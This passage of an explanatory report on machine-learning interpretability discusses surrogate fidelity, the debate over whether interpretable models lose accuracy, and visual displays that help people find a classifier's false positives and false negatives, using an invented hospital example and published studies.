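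For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement gave the same most likely token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so the original's accuracy on them was 100% and the replacement's was 50%. The gap over all text should be smaller, because the test left out easy tokens and every token that the original gets wrong. Still, deploying the replacement instead of the original would probably reduce accuracy a lot.

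Ameisen and colleagues only study the replacement, and the original goes on producing the text. The no-penalty argument therefore applies, and the 50% is a measure of fidelity. (They use the model's internals as well as its outputs, but reading the internals doesn't change them.)

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction to the replacement model wherever it differs from the original, and hold fixed how the model moves information between tokens. The outputs then match exactly. The hospital's analyst could likewise add 0.022 to the LIME surrogate's output, which was 0.878 where $f$ returned 0.9. The two would then agree for this patient, but she would not have explained where the 0.022 comes from. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected model may still reach its output by different mechanisms. To check this, they disturb individual features and see whether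 the effects fit the explanation. The effects generally fit, with some deviations.

### Where the cost goes

One drawback of the hospital's surrogate is its imperfect fidelity to the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations in general as surrogates and separates two sources of error. The family of allowed explanations may be too simple to contain a good one, or the analyst may have made too few queries to find it. In the heart drug and blood pressure example, more queries would not have improved the linear surrogate because it already used every combination.

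Queries also take computing time. To label 1,000 patients, the hospital runs $f$ 1,000 times. If it explained every label with LIME, using 5,000 samples each, it would run $f$ another five million times. Ribeiro and colleagues reported three seconds per explanation for a random forest on a laptop, so at that rate this might take less than an hour. The extra queries matter more if $f$ is a large language model and the hospital pays for each prompt. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) fits surrogates to language models by prompting them extensively about simulated patients.

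The computing can be quick even when an LLM does the analyst's work. In the stroke study by Liu and Yang, GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 16 minutes and 12 calls to its code tool to audit one model, and never more than 32 minutes. A person would probably need longer than that to check its many problem reports by hand. Training a substitute can take much more computing. Those that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, had up to 30 million features. They say the initial training may take significant resources, though a team can reuse the substitutes in many later investigations.

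The hospital also has a second model to maintain. Whenever it retrains $f$, the old surrogate describes a model no longer in use, so the analyst has to fit a new surrogate and measure its fidelity again. The surrogate can also be unreliable for new kinds of patients, even if $f$ stays the same. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes a documented surrogate made of rules that each cover a limited region of inputs. If a case falls outside every region, the surrogate gives no explanation and the system starts an update. This seems safer than a tree that returns a path for every patient, including those unlike anyone in the data used to fit it.

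### The model's accuracy and the doctor's

The no-penalty argument is about $f$'s labels, but the doctor makes the decisions and can overrule $f$. Explanations can therefore change how many patients she decides correctly for, even though $f$'s accuracy stays at 87%. If they lead her to overrule 30 wrong labels and 10 correct ones, she decides correctly for 890 patients, 20 more than if she had always followed $f$. If they lead her to overrule 10 wrong labels and 30 correct ones, she decides correctly for only 850.

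It also matters which patients $f$ gets wrong. Lipton notes that human supervision may always help if a model fails on cases that people classify correctly. If a plausible explanation leads a doctor to accept a label she would otherwise have overruled for such a patient, her decision gets worse while the model's accuracy stays the same.

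## Whether interpretable models are less accurate in the first place

A surrogate can explain the invented hospital's model without changing the model's 87% accuracy, but this is an advantage only if an interpretable model would have been less accurate. If a short decision tree could also label 870 of the 1,000 patients correctly, the hospital could use the tree and would have no black box to explain.

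### The belief in a trade-off

In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, called for proposals on explainable AI. The call included a chart with deep learning at the accurate end, decision trees at the explainable end and other methods in between. Many people believe that more accurate methods are harder to explain. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* describes this trade-off as frequent in machine learning, especially deep learning. According to *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), many practitioners are reluctant to give up the accuracy of black boxes and prefer to construct explanations afterwards.

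Rudin calls the chart "fictional" because it isn't based on data and its axes have no units. She also doubts that anyone could draw a fair version, since such a chart might compare a 1984 tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network.

According to *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of the field, complex models can be more accurate when the true relationship is complex, the data cover the range of each variable well, and there are enough data to fit a complex model. A hospital with 1,000 patient records may not have enough data.

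### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as age, blood pressure or number of past arrests. She argues that once analysts have prepared such data well, there is often no significant difference in performance between simple classifiers, such as logistic regression and lists of rules, and much more complex ones, such as neural networks, random forests and boosted trees (many small trees, each trained to correct the ones before it).

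She also argues that interpretability can increase accuracy. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Because the team could read its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did, a benefit that a benchmark on a fixed data set can't measure. The most accurate models in the end were sparse, meaning that they used few features.

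Her best-known example is a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its false positive and false negative rates were similar to those of COMPAS. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms, which have 130 entries each, will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

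The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems, though. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that, judging by its documentation, people could understand it if its maker published it. The comparison shows that a secret model was no more accurate than a public one, but COMPAS is too unlike a neural network or a random forest to represent them well.

The three-rule list came from an algorithm called CORELS, which looks for the rule list $h$ that minimises

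$$\frac{\text{number of training cases that } h \text{ gets wrong}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } h$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to reduce the training error by at least one percentage point. CORELS found the provably best rule list for the Broward data in under a minute. Standard tree algorithms choose one question at a time without revising earlier choices, and Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would be enough.

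A poor result for a standard tree doesn't show that every readable tree would do poorly. On Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data, the TREPAN tree came much closer to the network's accuracy than the C4.5 tree did, so most of the gap between the C4.5 tree and the network came from the C4.5 algorithm rather than from using a tree.

### Rashomon sets

If many different models fit a data set almost equally well, some of them may be simple. Leo Breiman called this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a family of models $\mathcal{F}$ as

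$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{h \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(h) \leq \hat{L}(h^*) + \theta\}$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the average loss on the training data, $h^*$ is the best model in the family and $\theta$ is how much worse a model may be and still count as good. If the best model mislabels 13% of the training patients and $\theta$ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the family that mislabels at most 14%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family that belongs to this set.

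To see why a large ratio is encouraging, suppose that one model in 1,000 is good and that the family includes 10,000 simple models. If the simple models were a random selection from the family, the chance that none of them was good would be below one in 20,000. If only one model in a million were good, the chance that any of the simple models was good would be about 1%.

But simple models are not a random sample of all models. Suppose an illness affects people who have exactly one of two genetic markers, and all four combinations are equally common. Countless neural networks could learn this rule. An additive model with a threshold can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, which limits its accuracy to 75%, while a decision tree that checks one marker and then the other classifies everyone correctly. Whether an accurate simple model exists therefore depends on the kind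 of simplicity the analyst wants. Semenova and colleagues need assumptions about how well simple models approximate complex ones to prove that one exists.

They also suggest a quick test, which is to run several standard algorithms and compare their performance. If they all perform similarly without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to be worth the effort. The test is useful because the search can be very slow, but similar scores do not prove that the set is large.

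Noise in the data is another reason to think interpretable models can be accurate. A complex model can fit random variation in the training data, which doesn't help it predict new cases. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that practitioners who suspect some noise should expect simpler models to perform well, even if they don't know how much noise there is. Medical outcomes and arrests are surely noisy, unlike the label of a clear photograph of a dog.

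### Comparisons on tabular data

There are fewer direct comparisons of interpretable and black-box models than the strong opinions on both sides suggest. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still says there is limited guidance on how interpretable models perform.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. After 68,500 model runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability, which still allows for a gap on some data sets. INSEAD Knowledge reports a comparison on nearly 100 benchmark data sets in which a more explainable model was no less accurate on almost 70% of them. This supports Rudin, but the more explainable model was less accurate on the other 30% or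 so, and a hospital can't know in advance which group its own data belong to.

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested three black-box models and four interpretable ones on two public-policy tasks. One was to find students at risk of failing, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to find houses worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. The school and the assessors could each deal with only a quarter of the cases, so the researchers also measured precision among the quarter that each model scored highest.

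| Task | Measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Students | Precision in the top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses | Accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Houses | Precision in the top quarter | 85% | 78% |

The black boxes were barely more accurate than the interpretable models. But if assessors visited a quarter of the 21,613 houses, the black boxes' higher precision would give them nearly 380 more houses above the price limit. The accuracy and precision figures for the housing data are also hard to reconcile. About a quarter of the houses are above the limit, so a model that labelled exactly its top quarter positive would classify about 92.5% of all houses correctly if its precision were 85%, and about 89% if its precision were 78%. The near-tie in accuracy may partly reflect the models' thresholds, or the researchers may have counted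 precision only over houses that the model had also labelled positive.

Newer black boxes may have widened the gap. AIMultiple, an industry analyst site, tested neural networks already trained on many other tables. On medium-sized data sets that mix numbers and categories, the best of these networks had an average AUC of 0.855, compared with 0.834 for the best older method, a form of boosted trees. On the smallest data sets with only numbers, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.912 and the best model had 0.937. These results need independent confirmation, but older comparisons used weaker black boxes than those available now.

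When interpretable models are nearly as accurate as complex ones, the data may contain few patterns that only a complex model can capture. Liu and Yang, for example, trained four kinds of model on stroke records and found them about equally accurate.

### Rebuilding a predictor from an explanation

In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer compared black boxes, an interpretable model and explanations on the same scale. They trained four kinds of black box (random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines) on 13 public data sets and repeated everything on 20 random splits into training and test cases. AUC applies only to the eight data sets with two classes. These eight concern breast tumours, diabetes, heart disease, speech sounds, biodegradable chemicals, spam, red wine and white wine, and have between 270 and 5,404 cases each.

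To rebuild a predictor from SHAP, they calculate SHAP values for a sample of training cases. At the invented hospital, they would sort the patients by age into 20 equal groups, average the SHAP values for age within each group, and join the averages into a curve. They would do the same for every other feature. For a new patient, they would read one number off each curve and add these numbers to the average score. If the average is 0.23 and the curves give +0.12 for age, +0.20 for the heart drug and −0.05 for blood pressure, the rebuilt prediction is 0.50. The method uses no diagnoses beyond those used to train the black box.

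They did the same with LIME, with partial dependence plots and with accumulated local effects (ALE), which build a curve from the small changes in $f$ between neighbouring values of a feature. For comparison, they fitted an additive model and a linear model directly to the true outcomes. The last column converts each AUC into the number of pairs, out of 1,000 with one positive and one negative case, that the predictor would put in the wrong order:

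| Predictor | AUC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of the four kinds) | 0.917 | 83 |
| Additive model fitted to outcomes | 0.900 | 100 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 105 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 | 110 |
| Linear model fitted to outcomes | 0.883 | 117 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 | 130 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 155 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's view but don't settle the matter. The additive model puts about 20% more pairs in the wrong order than the black boxes do, so interpretability did reduce accuracy here. Since the SHAP predictor nearly matches the additive model, they conclude that a hospital using a black box with SHAP would keep the accuracy and lose little of what the additive model would have shown.

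The gap could be larger or smaller than 0.017 in practice. A hospital would use the best of the four black boxes, not their average, which could widen the gap. An interpretable model could narrow it by including a few products of two features, which this additive model did not. The figure of 0.017 is also an average over eight data sets, and it would be the same if the gap were 0.136 on one and zero on the other seven. The published intervals are narrow, but they only cover variation between random splits of the same data. Selbæk and Hammer also chose data sets with mostly continuous features, so the gap may be different for hospital records that consist largely of yes-or-no facts.

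The second half of their conclusion seems weaker. An AUC of 0.895 shows that the SHAP curves are good at predicting outcomes, but an explanation is supposed to describe the black box. Against the black boxes' own outputs, the SHAP predictor had an average $R^2$ of 0.80 over all 13 data sets, so the curves missed about a fifth of the variation. ALE reached 0.71, partial dependence 0.70 and LIME 0.54. (When the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, all four fell below zero, so the scores do depend on what the explanations contain.)

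Selbæk and Hammer are reassured by their proof for independent features, and they estimate that dependence between features lowers $R^2$ by 1% to 2% for typical tabular data. That estimate comes from artificial data with mild correlations. On their real data, letting a regression rescale the partial dependence curves raised $R^2$ from 0.70 to 0.81, or about 15%. For SHAP, $R^2$ rose only from 0.80 to 0.82.

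They also built curves from the black box's average prediction at each feature value, without using any explanation method. After the same rescaling, these curves reached 0.78. SHAP, partial dependence and ALE did slightly better, but LIME reached only 0.76.

Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap between the additive predictors and the black boxes to interactions. If they are right, a doctor can't learn from the SHAP curves what makes the black box better. The additive model would give her slightly worse predictions, but its curves would be exactly what it computes.

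### Images and text

Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major performance gains in computer vision. A single pixel has no fixed meaning, unlike a patient's age, which means the same thing in every record. Moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel, even though the picture still shows the same dog. A linear model or short tree that works on raw pixels therefore has few meaningful features to use. Words have a milder version of this problem because their meaning depends on the words around them.

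Interpretable models for images or text therefore usually have only a readable last step, as in the concept bottlenecks and wrapper boxes of the previous section. Rudin believes that vision models can have some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. But the network underneath models like these is still a black box, so they are not examples of a fully readable model matching a deep network. For images and text, replacing the black box with a fully readable model probably does reduce accuracy, and using a surrogate avoids that loss.

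### When a small gap justifies a black box

Suppose the invented hospital's analyst makes a serious attempt at an interpretable model, and it labels 860 patients correctly where $f$ labels 870. If the two models disagree on 70 patients, $f$ labels 40 of them correctly and the interpretable model labels the other 30 correctly. Two equally accurate models would produce a split at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time. The hospital would need data on more patients before it could say that $f$ is more accurate.

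The kind of error matters too. If a missed illness again counts as much as nine false alarms, $f$ causes a total harm of 530. An interpretable model with 860 correct labels makes 140 errors. If these are 70 false alarms and 70 missed illnesses, the harm is 700, a serious increase even though accuracy is only one point lower. If they are 95 false alarms and 45 missed illnesses, the harm is 500, and the less accurate model is the better choice.

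An interpretable model also makes it easier to use information that isn't in the data. Rudin points out that COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. A judge who can read the model knows which facts she still has to take into account, whereas a surrogate for a secret model might make it look as if the model uses a factor that it doesn't. This matters most when somebody is entitled to the actual reason for a decision, such as a prisoner refused parole. A difference in accuracy of one or two percentage points then seems a poor reason to choose a black box.

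The case for a black box with a surrogate is stronger if the accuracy gap persists in new data, the interpretable model's extra errors would be serious, and people need the explanation mainly to look for suspicious patterns that they can then check. A tax office choosing which houses to inspect might reasonably use a surrogate, since an inspector will see the house before anyone changes the tax. The interpretable model may also help less there than its supporters expect. In a survey by Bell and colleagues, with 168 participants for each task, people on average predicted the output of the interpretable models no better than that of the black boxes.

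Building a good interpretable model takes expertise and computing time, and an organisation that sells black boxes has little reason to build one. Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The first would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The second, weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems more practical, because a regulator wouldn't have to decide what counts as equal performance. The hospital would have to publish the interpretable model's 860 next to the black box's 870, and its doctors and patients could ask whether the difference justified using the black box.

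## How explanations are displayed to find false positives and false negatives

An analyst computes an explanation from the black-box model and the patient's record. Neither contains the true diagnosis, so the explanation can't either. Two patients at the invented hospital could have identical records. The model $f$ would give both a score of 0.9, and both would get the same explanation, in which a heart drug adds 0.4 to the score and high blood pressure adds 0.2. If one patient is ill and the other is healthy, the first label is a true positive and the second a false positive, but the analyst can't tell from the explanation which is which.

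*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) argues more generally that explanations can show people how a model divides up the cases, but add no information about the right answers or the model's errors unless people bring their own intuitions about the task. A doctor would suspect that the label is wrong only if she saw the explanation and knew that the heart drug has nothing to do with the disease.

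### Known errors and suspected errors

For past patients, the hospital has the true diagnoses and can list all 130 errors without any explanation. It displays explanations to see what the errors have in common, so that somebody can correct the model or the data. A new patient has no diagnosis yet. The doctor has only a label and an explanation, so she can suspect an error only if the stated reasons look wrong to her.

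She can use the past cases to check how reliable such a suspicion is. Suppose $f$ labelled 90 patients positive mainly because of the heart drug, and 70 of them turned out to be healthy. Positive labels based mainly on the drug are then wrong 78% of the time, compared with 35% for positive labels in general. If doctors overruled all 90, they would remove 70 false positives and create 20 false negatives, and accuracy would rise from 87% to 92%. But if a missed illness again counts as much as nine false alarms, the total harm would rise from 530 to 640. The doctors would do better to treat the suspicion as a reason for another test.

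A bad reason doesn't always mean a wrong label. The newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" was still usually right. An explanation can also look sensible when the label is wrong, as when a healthy patient is labelled as ill because she has exactly the symptoms that usually indicate the disease.

False negatives are probably harder to suspect than false positives. The explanation of a negative label shows what kept the score low, such as the patient's youth or normal blood pressure. The sign of illness may be something that $f$ did not use or never received, in which case the doctor has to think of it herself.

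### Bars and heat maps for a single case

The simplest display of a feature attribution is a bar chart with one bar per feature. A bar's length shows how much the feature changed the score, and its colour or direction shows whether the feature raised or lowered it. For the patient with a score of 0.9, the chart would start at the base value of 0.3 and add a bar of 0.4 for the drug and one of 0.2 for blood pressure. The doctor reads the longest bar first and asks whether that feature should matter so much.

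In *DeforestVis*, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2023) put bars like these into a table with one row per test case, next to the true and predicted classes. One row shows a benign breast tumour that the model in the table labelled malignant. The longest bar, for clump thickness, favours the correct class. The next longest, which makes up about 16% of the total contribution, belongs to a feature of the cell nuclei and favours "malignant" because the tumour's value lies slightly above the rule's threshold of 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the threshold to 0.45 would remove this false positive, but the researchers warn that some malignant tumours would then fall on the benign side of the threshold.

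The predictions in this table come from the surrogate, so the errors it lists are the surrogate's. In the tumour example, the surrogate matched the black box on all the training cases, so the two models probably make much the same errors. In another example, the surrogate chosen to show to doctors had a fidelity of just over 90%. A surrogate like that may differ from the black box mostly on the black box's errors, and then the table would list different cases from the ones the black box got wrong.

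A heat map shows the attributions for an image, as bars do for a patient's record. The software colours each patch by its attribution, and the viewer checks whether the strongly coloured patches contain what the label refers to. Text displays colour words in the same way. Heat maps are good at showing when a model relied on something irrelevant. If a skin-cancer model's heat map strongly colours a ruler at the edge of the photograph, a doctor has good reason to doubt the label.

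The map is less helpful if it highlights the mole itself, because it shows the doctor where the important pixels are but not whether the model responded to the mole's colour, border or size. The map for a harmless mole labelled positive might look just like the map for a real melanoma. Attribution bars partly avoid this problem because each bar is labelled with a feature whose value the doctor can look up.

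### One false positive against typical values

A doctor may also want to know how unusual the patient is. *ViCE* (Gomez, Holter and colleagues, 2020) presents a display with one column per feature. The shading in each column shows how common each value is in the data set, and a marker shows the patient's value. The display also gives the model's score and, if somebody has entered the true diagnosis, whether the model's label is correct.

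Gomez and colleagues give the example of a false positive from a model that predicts diabetes. The patient's age and glucose level are clearly above average, which they suggest may have contributed to the error. Users can also set the shading to show only people with diabetes or only people without it. If the patient's values are typical of people with diabetes, the mistake is understandable, and a doctor with only these facts might have made it too.

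But the model didn't necessarily use a feature just because its value is unusual. To find out what would change the label, the software divides each feature into ten ranges. It queries the model to test moving each feature up or down by one range, keeps the change that brings the score closest to the other label, and repeats this until the label flips. The search fails if flipping the label would require changing more than five features or moving any feature by more than five ranges. Without fitting a surrogate, this method gives a counterfactual explanation, meaning a small set of changes that would have led to a different label.

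For this patient, who doesn't have diabetes, the label would become negative if blood pressure and skin thickness were slightly higher. Higher blood pressure would change only the label, so the paper is wrong to present this as what the patient would need to do to become healthy. The change is more useful as a warning about the model. A doctor would not expect higher blood pressure to lower the risk of diabetes, so she might ask the developers to check how the model uses it.

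The search doesn't require the true diagnosis, so it also works for new patients. However, it mostly finds changes for scores near 50%. A false positive with a score of 95% may have no counterfactual within the limits, which leaves the doctor with only the comparison with typical values.

### Surrogate trees and rules coloured by outcome

To see what many errors have in common, an analyst needs a display that groups cases. A surrogate tree or rule set already divides the cases into groups, so she can draw it and colour each group by the outcomes of its cases.

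*Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) draws each node of a surrogate tree as a pie chart. The size of the pie shows how many cases reach the node, and the slices show the mix of labels. A table next to the tree has one row per leaf and one column per feature, with a small bar for the range of values that the leaf allows. Users can collapse branches they don't need, and often have to because the trees can be large. On a credit data set, the tree needed 101 nodes to match a neural network on 94% of cases and 325 to match it on all of them.

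The display shows the fidelity of each leaf but does not compare labels with the true labels. Since the tree learned from the black box's labels, a two-coloured pie presumably means that the surrogate has grouped cases with different labels. A user could easily misread such a pie as a sign that the black box makes mistakes there. Five people with machine-learning experience tried the tool, and one spotted many outliers from the pies.

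*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) presents SuRE, a system that marks the black box's errors. SuRE builds short surrogate rules such as "insulin below 115, glucose below 136 and age below 37.3" and draws each one as a small square whose size shows how many cases the rule covers. Coloured segments show the labels, and the shaded part of each shows the cases the black box got wrong. Squares whose rules use the same feature in their last condition are in the same column, so an analyst can look down the glucose column for heavy shading.

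The team tested whether 24 students with some experience of machine learning could read the squares. There were two questions about error rates, and 23 students answered one correctly and all 24 answered the other correctly. They did very well with a display they had never seen before, but the test shows only that they could read it, not that they could work out why the model had failed.

Seven data experts from a bank then explored a loan model with SuRE and said aloud what they wanted to know. The team sorted 53 of their questions into categories, and only three were about what leads to errors. SuRE only partly supported these, because its rules imitate the black box's predictions and not its mistakes. If most of the errors in a group come from patients on the heart drug but no rule mentions the drug, the analyst will see a heavily shaded square and not know why the errors occur. With labelled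 data, she could fit a second small tree that predicts where $f$ is wrong.

The bank's experts almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at once. Those who knew the lending business mostly used the system to check their hunches, while the others browsed. This fits the argument that people can use explanations to find errors only if they have intuitions about the task.

DeforestVis takes the preference for short rules to its limit. Its surrogate is a weighted vote among trees that ask only one question each, and the display adds up the votes for each feature in a bar coloured by class. Three such trees reproduced more than 97% of the black box's labels on the tumour data used for training. The three displays look similar, but a user has to know whose errors she is looking at:

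| Display | What the colours show | Errors it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Di Castro and Bertini | Mix of labels at each node | None, only the surrogate's fidelity |
| Yuan and colleagues | Mix of labels under each rule | The black box's |
| Chatzimparmpas and colleagues | Class that each rule or feature favours | The surrogate's |

### Errors in a model of hospital admissions

*A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) describes how the emergency department at NYU Langone Medical Center looked for patterns in its model's errors. The department wanted to know early which patients it would admit, because preparing a hospital bed takes about two hours and the patient occupies an emergency bed in the meantime. The first useful information on record is the medication the doctor orders, so the team tried to predict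 admission from medication alone.

The data covered 5,980 patients, 28% of whom were admitted, and 398 medications. The team trained several models on 1,196 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,784. A neural network had a test AUC of 0.80, barely better than the 0.79 of logistic regression, which people can in principle read, though few would read all 398 coefficients. The team studied the neural network and reports similar results for the other models of comparable quality.

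#### Explaining a label by removing features

The explanations did not come from a surrogate. Krause and colleagues adapted a method that Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, developed for text. It explains a document's label by finding a small set of words whose removal would change the label. For a patient with a set of medications $v$ and a label $L(v)$, the method looks for a small set $E$ such that

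$$L(v \setminus E) \neq L(v)$$

where $v \setminus E$ is the patient's record without the medications in $E$. Suppose a patient received saline, a painkiller and the antibiotic vancomycin, and the network's score is 0.70. The threshold in this study was 0.531, so the label is "admit". The software removes each medication in turn and queries the network. If the score drops to 0.66 without saline, 0.68 without the painkiller and 0.45 without vancomycin, it removes vancomycin. The label has now changed, so the explanation is "vancomycin". If it had not changed, the software would have gone on to remove a second medication.

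The method queries the black box directly, so the analyst does not have to worry about a surrogate's fidelity. But it can take several hours even for small data sets, and in this form it works only for features that are present or absent. Gomez and colleagues extended it to numeric features for the diabetes example.

When the label stays the same even after the software has removed everything in a patient's record, Krause and colleagues use the whole record as the explanation. A patient who received only saline therefore always gets the explanation "saline", whether or not saline affects the label.

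#### What the groups showed

The team grouped patients who had the same explanation and drew each group as a row. A bar in each row shows the true and false positives and negatives. Blue marks predicted admissions, orange marks predicted discharges, and hatching marks wrong predictions. A button at the end of each row opens the individual records.

Saline was the most common explanation, and a contrast medium that doctors give before certain scans also stood out for its errors:

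| Explanation | Patients | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saline | 313 | 6 | 7 | 93 | 207 | 32% |
| Contrast medium | 103 | 19 | 26 | 12 | 46 | 37% |

If the network had labelled everyone in these groups negative, it would have made 99 errors in the saline group and 31 in the contrast group. It made 100 and 38, so its predictions for these patients were slightly less accurate than labelling them all negative.

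The display also gives each group's odds ratio, which is the odds of admission inside the group divided by the odds outside it. For saline, the published counts give an odds ratio of about 1.2, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 1.6. Since the interval includes 1, saline on its own is a weak predictor of admission. Vancomycin is a much stronger predictor, as 136 of the 185 patients in its group were admitted.

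The individual records showed why the saline errors occurred. The network predicted admission for patients who had received saline with other drugs, and discharge for those who had received only saline. Any model must give the same label to patients with identical records. About 31% of the saline patients with a negative label were in fact admitted, so "negative" was the best available label and the 93 false negatives were unavoidable with these data. Krause and colleagues conclude that the network gave saline predictive power although the signal was weak. That seems too strong for the patients who received nothing else, because the method could not have explained their predictions any other way.

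The doctor on the team could explain the contrast medium. Its use shows that somebody ordered a scan, but not what the scan found, and the decision to admit may depend on the result. No amount of training on medication records would fix this. The analysts could have found other drugs that separated the errors from the correct labels in this group, but they recognised that this would be fitting a rule to the test data.

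#### A larger data set and a suspiciously good model

The team then collected a new data set of 154,580 patients, of whom 20% were admitted. It included final diagnoses, which they hoped would resolve the ambiguous cases. They first trained the models without the diagnoses, and the neural network's AUC fell to 0.68. A chart of the scores had a tall spike at one value, made up of 62,776 patients with no medication on record, about half of the 123,664 in the test set.

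The network predicted discharge for all of them, but 11,394 had been admitted. These false negatives were 46% of all the admitted patients in the test set. Krause and colleagues suspect that the hospital had failed to record some medications. The first data set had left out patients without medication, and when the team removed them from the new one, the AUC returned to 0.80. (A simple count of empty records would also have found this problem, but the display gave the team a reason to look.)

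Including the diagnoses raised the AUC to 0.88. The new explanations consisted almost entirely of diagnoses, and some groups had hardly any exceptions. For example, 114 of the 115 patients in the sepsis group were admitted. The largest group, with 2,619 patients, had the diagnosis "unspecified", and about 80% of them were admitted. The hospital had once let doctors leave out the diagnosis if they admitted the patient, so in those cases the missing diagnosis was a consequence of the decision the model was supposed to predict.

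This made the team distrust the better score. Doctors decide on admission at about the time they make the final diagnosis, so a model that needs the diagnosis predicts too late to save the two hours. It also worked roughly like a table of how often each diagnosis leads to admission. The team considered the medication-only model more useful despite its lower AUC, because doctors could learn which of its predictions to accept early and which to wait on. They found the flaw in the model that used diagnoses by looking at groups where it was nearly always right, so a display that showed only errors would have hidden the flaw.

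#### What a case study can show

The case shows that grouped explanations can lead experts to real problems. It doesn't show that the experts needed the explanations, because there was no control group. A similar team given the same data with only the confusion matrix and a table of error rates for each medication might have identified saline and the contrast medium as well. The doctor and the machine-learning expert who used the tool were also co-authors of the paper and had worked with the tool's designers for a year.

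Enrico Bertini co-authored this study and the work on SuRE, the pie-chart trees and the diabetes display, so much of the evidence on these tools comes from one circle of researchers. The next section covers controlled experiments, which are a better test of whether explanations help.

### People who confuse the two kinds of error

All these displays rely on users knowing what a false positive is. Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman tested this with 18 people in *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*. Six worked with machine learning, six with mathematics but not machine learning, and six with neither. Each person used one of three displays to answer 15 questions, such as which threshold would be best for detecting cancer cells. These three displays showed only errors, without explanations of the model.

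Ten of the 18 participants had trouble with the direction of the errors, for instance mixing up false positives and false negatives. They came from all three groups, so the problem was not limited to lay users. Twelve had difficulty with the terms themselves. Some thought "positive" referred to the true class rather than the model's label, and others found it odd that "false negative" combines two words that both sound like "no".

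Five of the six people who used the confusion matrix mixed up false positives and false negatives. Its rows and columns have the same class names, and people forgot which stood for the truth and which for the prediction. ROC curves show rates without the number of cases behind them, and nearly everyone had to keep going back to the formulas.

SuRE's coloured squares could cause the same confusion. The shaded part of the positive segment contains false positives if a segment's colour stands for the model's label, but false negatives if the colour stands for the true label. A legend has to make clear which label the colour stands for.

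The third display, Classee, was the researchers' own design. It uses ordinary bars and plain counts. One bar contains everybody who is truly positive and the other everybody who is truly negative, and a horizontal zero line runs through both. Cases that the model labelled positive are above the line, and cases that it labelled negative are below it. For the invented hospital, the chart would look like this:

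| | Bar for the 200 ill patients | Bar for the 800 healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Above the line (labelled positive) | 150 true positives, blue | 80 false positives, black |
| Below the line (labelled negative) | 50 false negatives, red | 720 true negatives, grey |

The bars show the same numbers as a confusion matrix, but the viewer doesn't have to remember what the rows and columns mean. Vivid colours mark ill patients, and black or grey marks healthy ones. A doctor can judge sensitivity by comparing the blue and red parts of one bar, and precision by comparing the blue and black parts above the line.

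On questions about two classes, the machine-learning and mathematics experts made almost no mistakes with any display. The non-experts made more mistakes. Those using the table were overconfident in their wrong answers, while those using Classee were less sure of theirs. Questions about several classes were harder. From the fourth one onwards, most answers given with the table and the ROC display were wrong. With Classee, wrong answers became rare after that question, apparently because people had got used to the chart.

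These results are promising but weak. Only two people from each group used each display, and Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues say the numbers don't generalise. They also say the colours in their version of the table were not ideal, because one colour scale covered columns with very different ranges, which may have put the table at a disadvantage.

Renaming the errors would be an easier improvement. Several participants replaced the technical terms with their own phrases, such as "falsely discarded". The hospital could label its two groups of errors "healthy but flagged" and "ill but missed", so that each label includes both the person's true condition and the model's result.

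## Whether people find more errors when they see explanations

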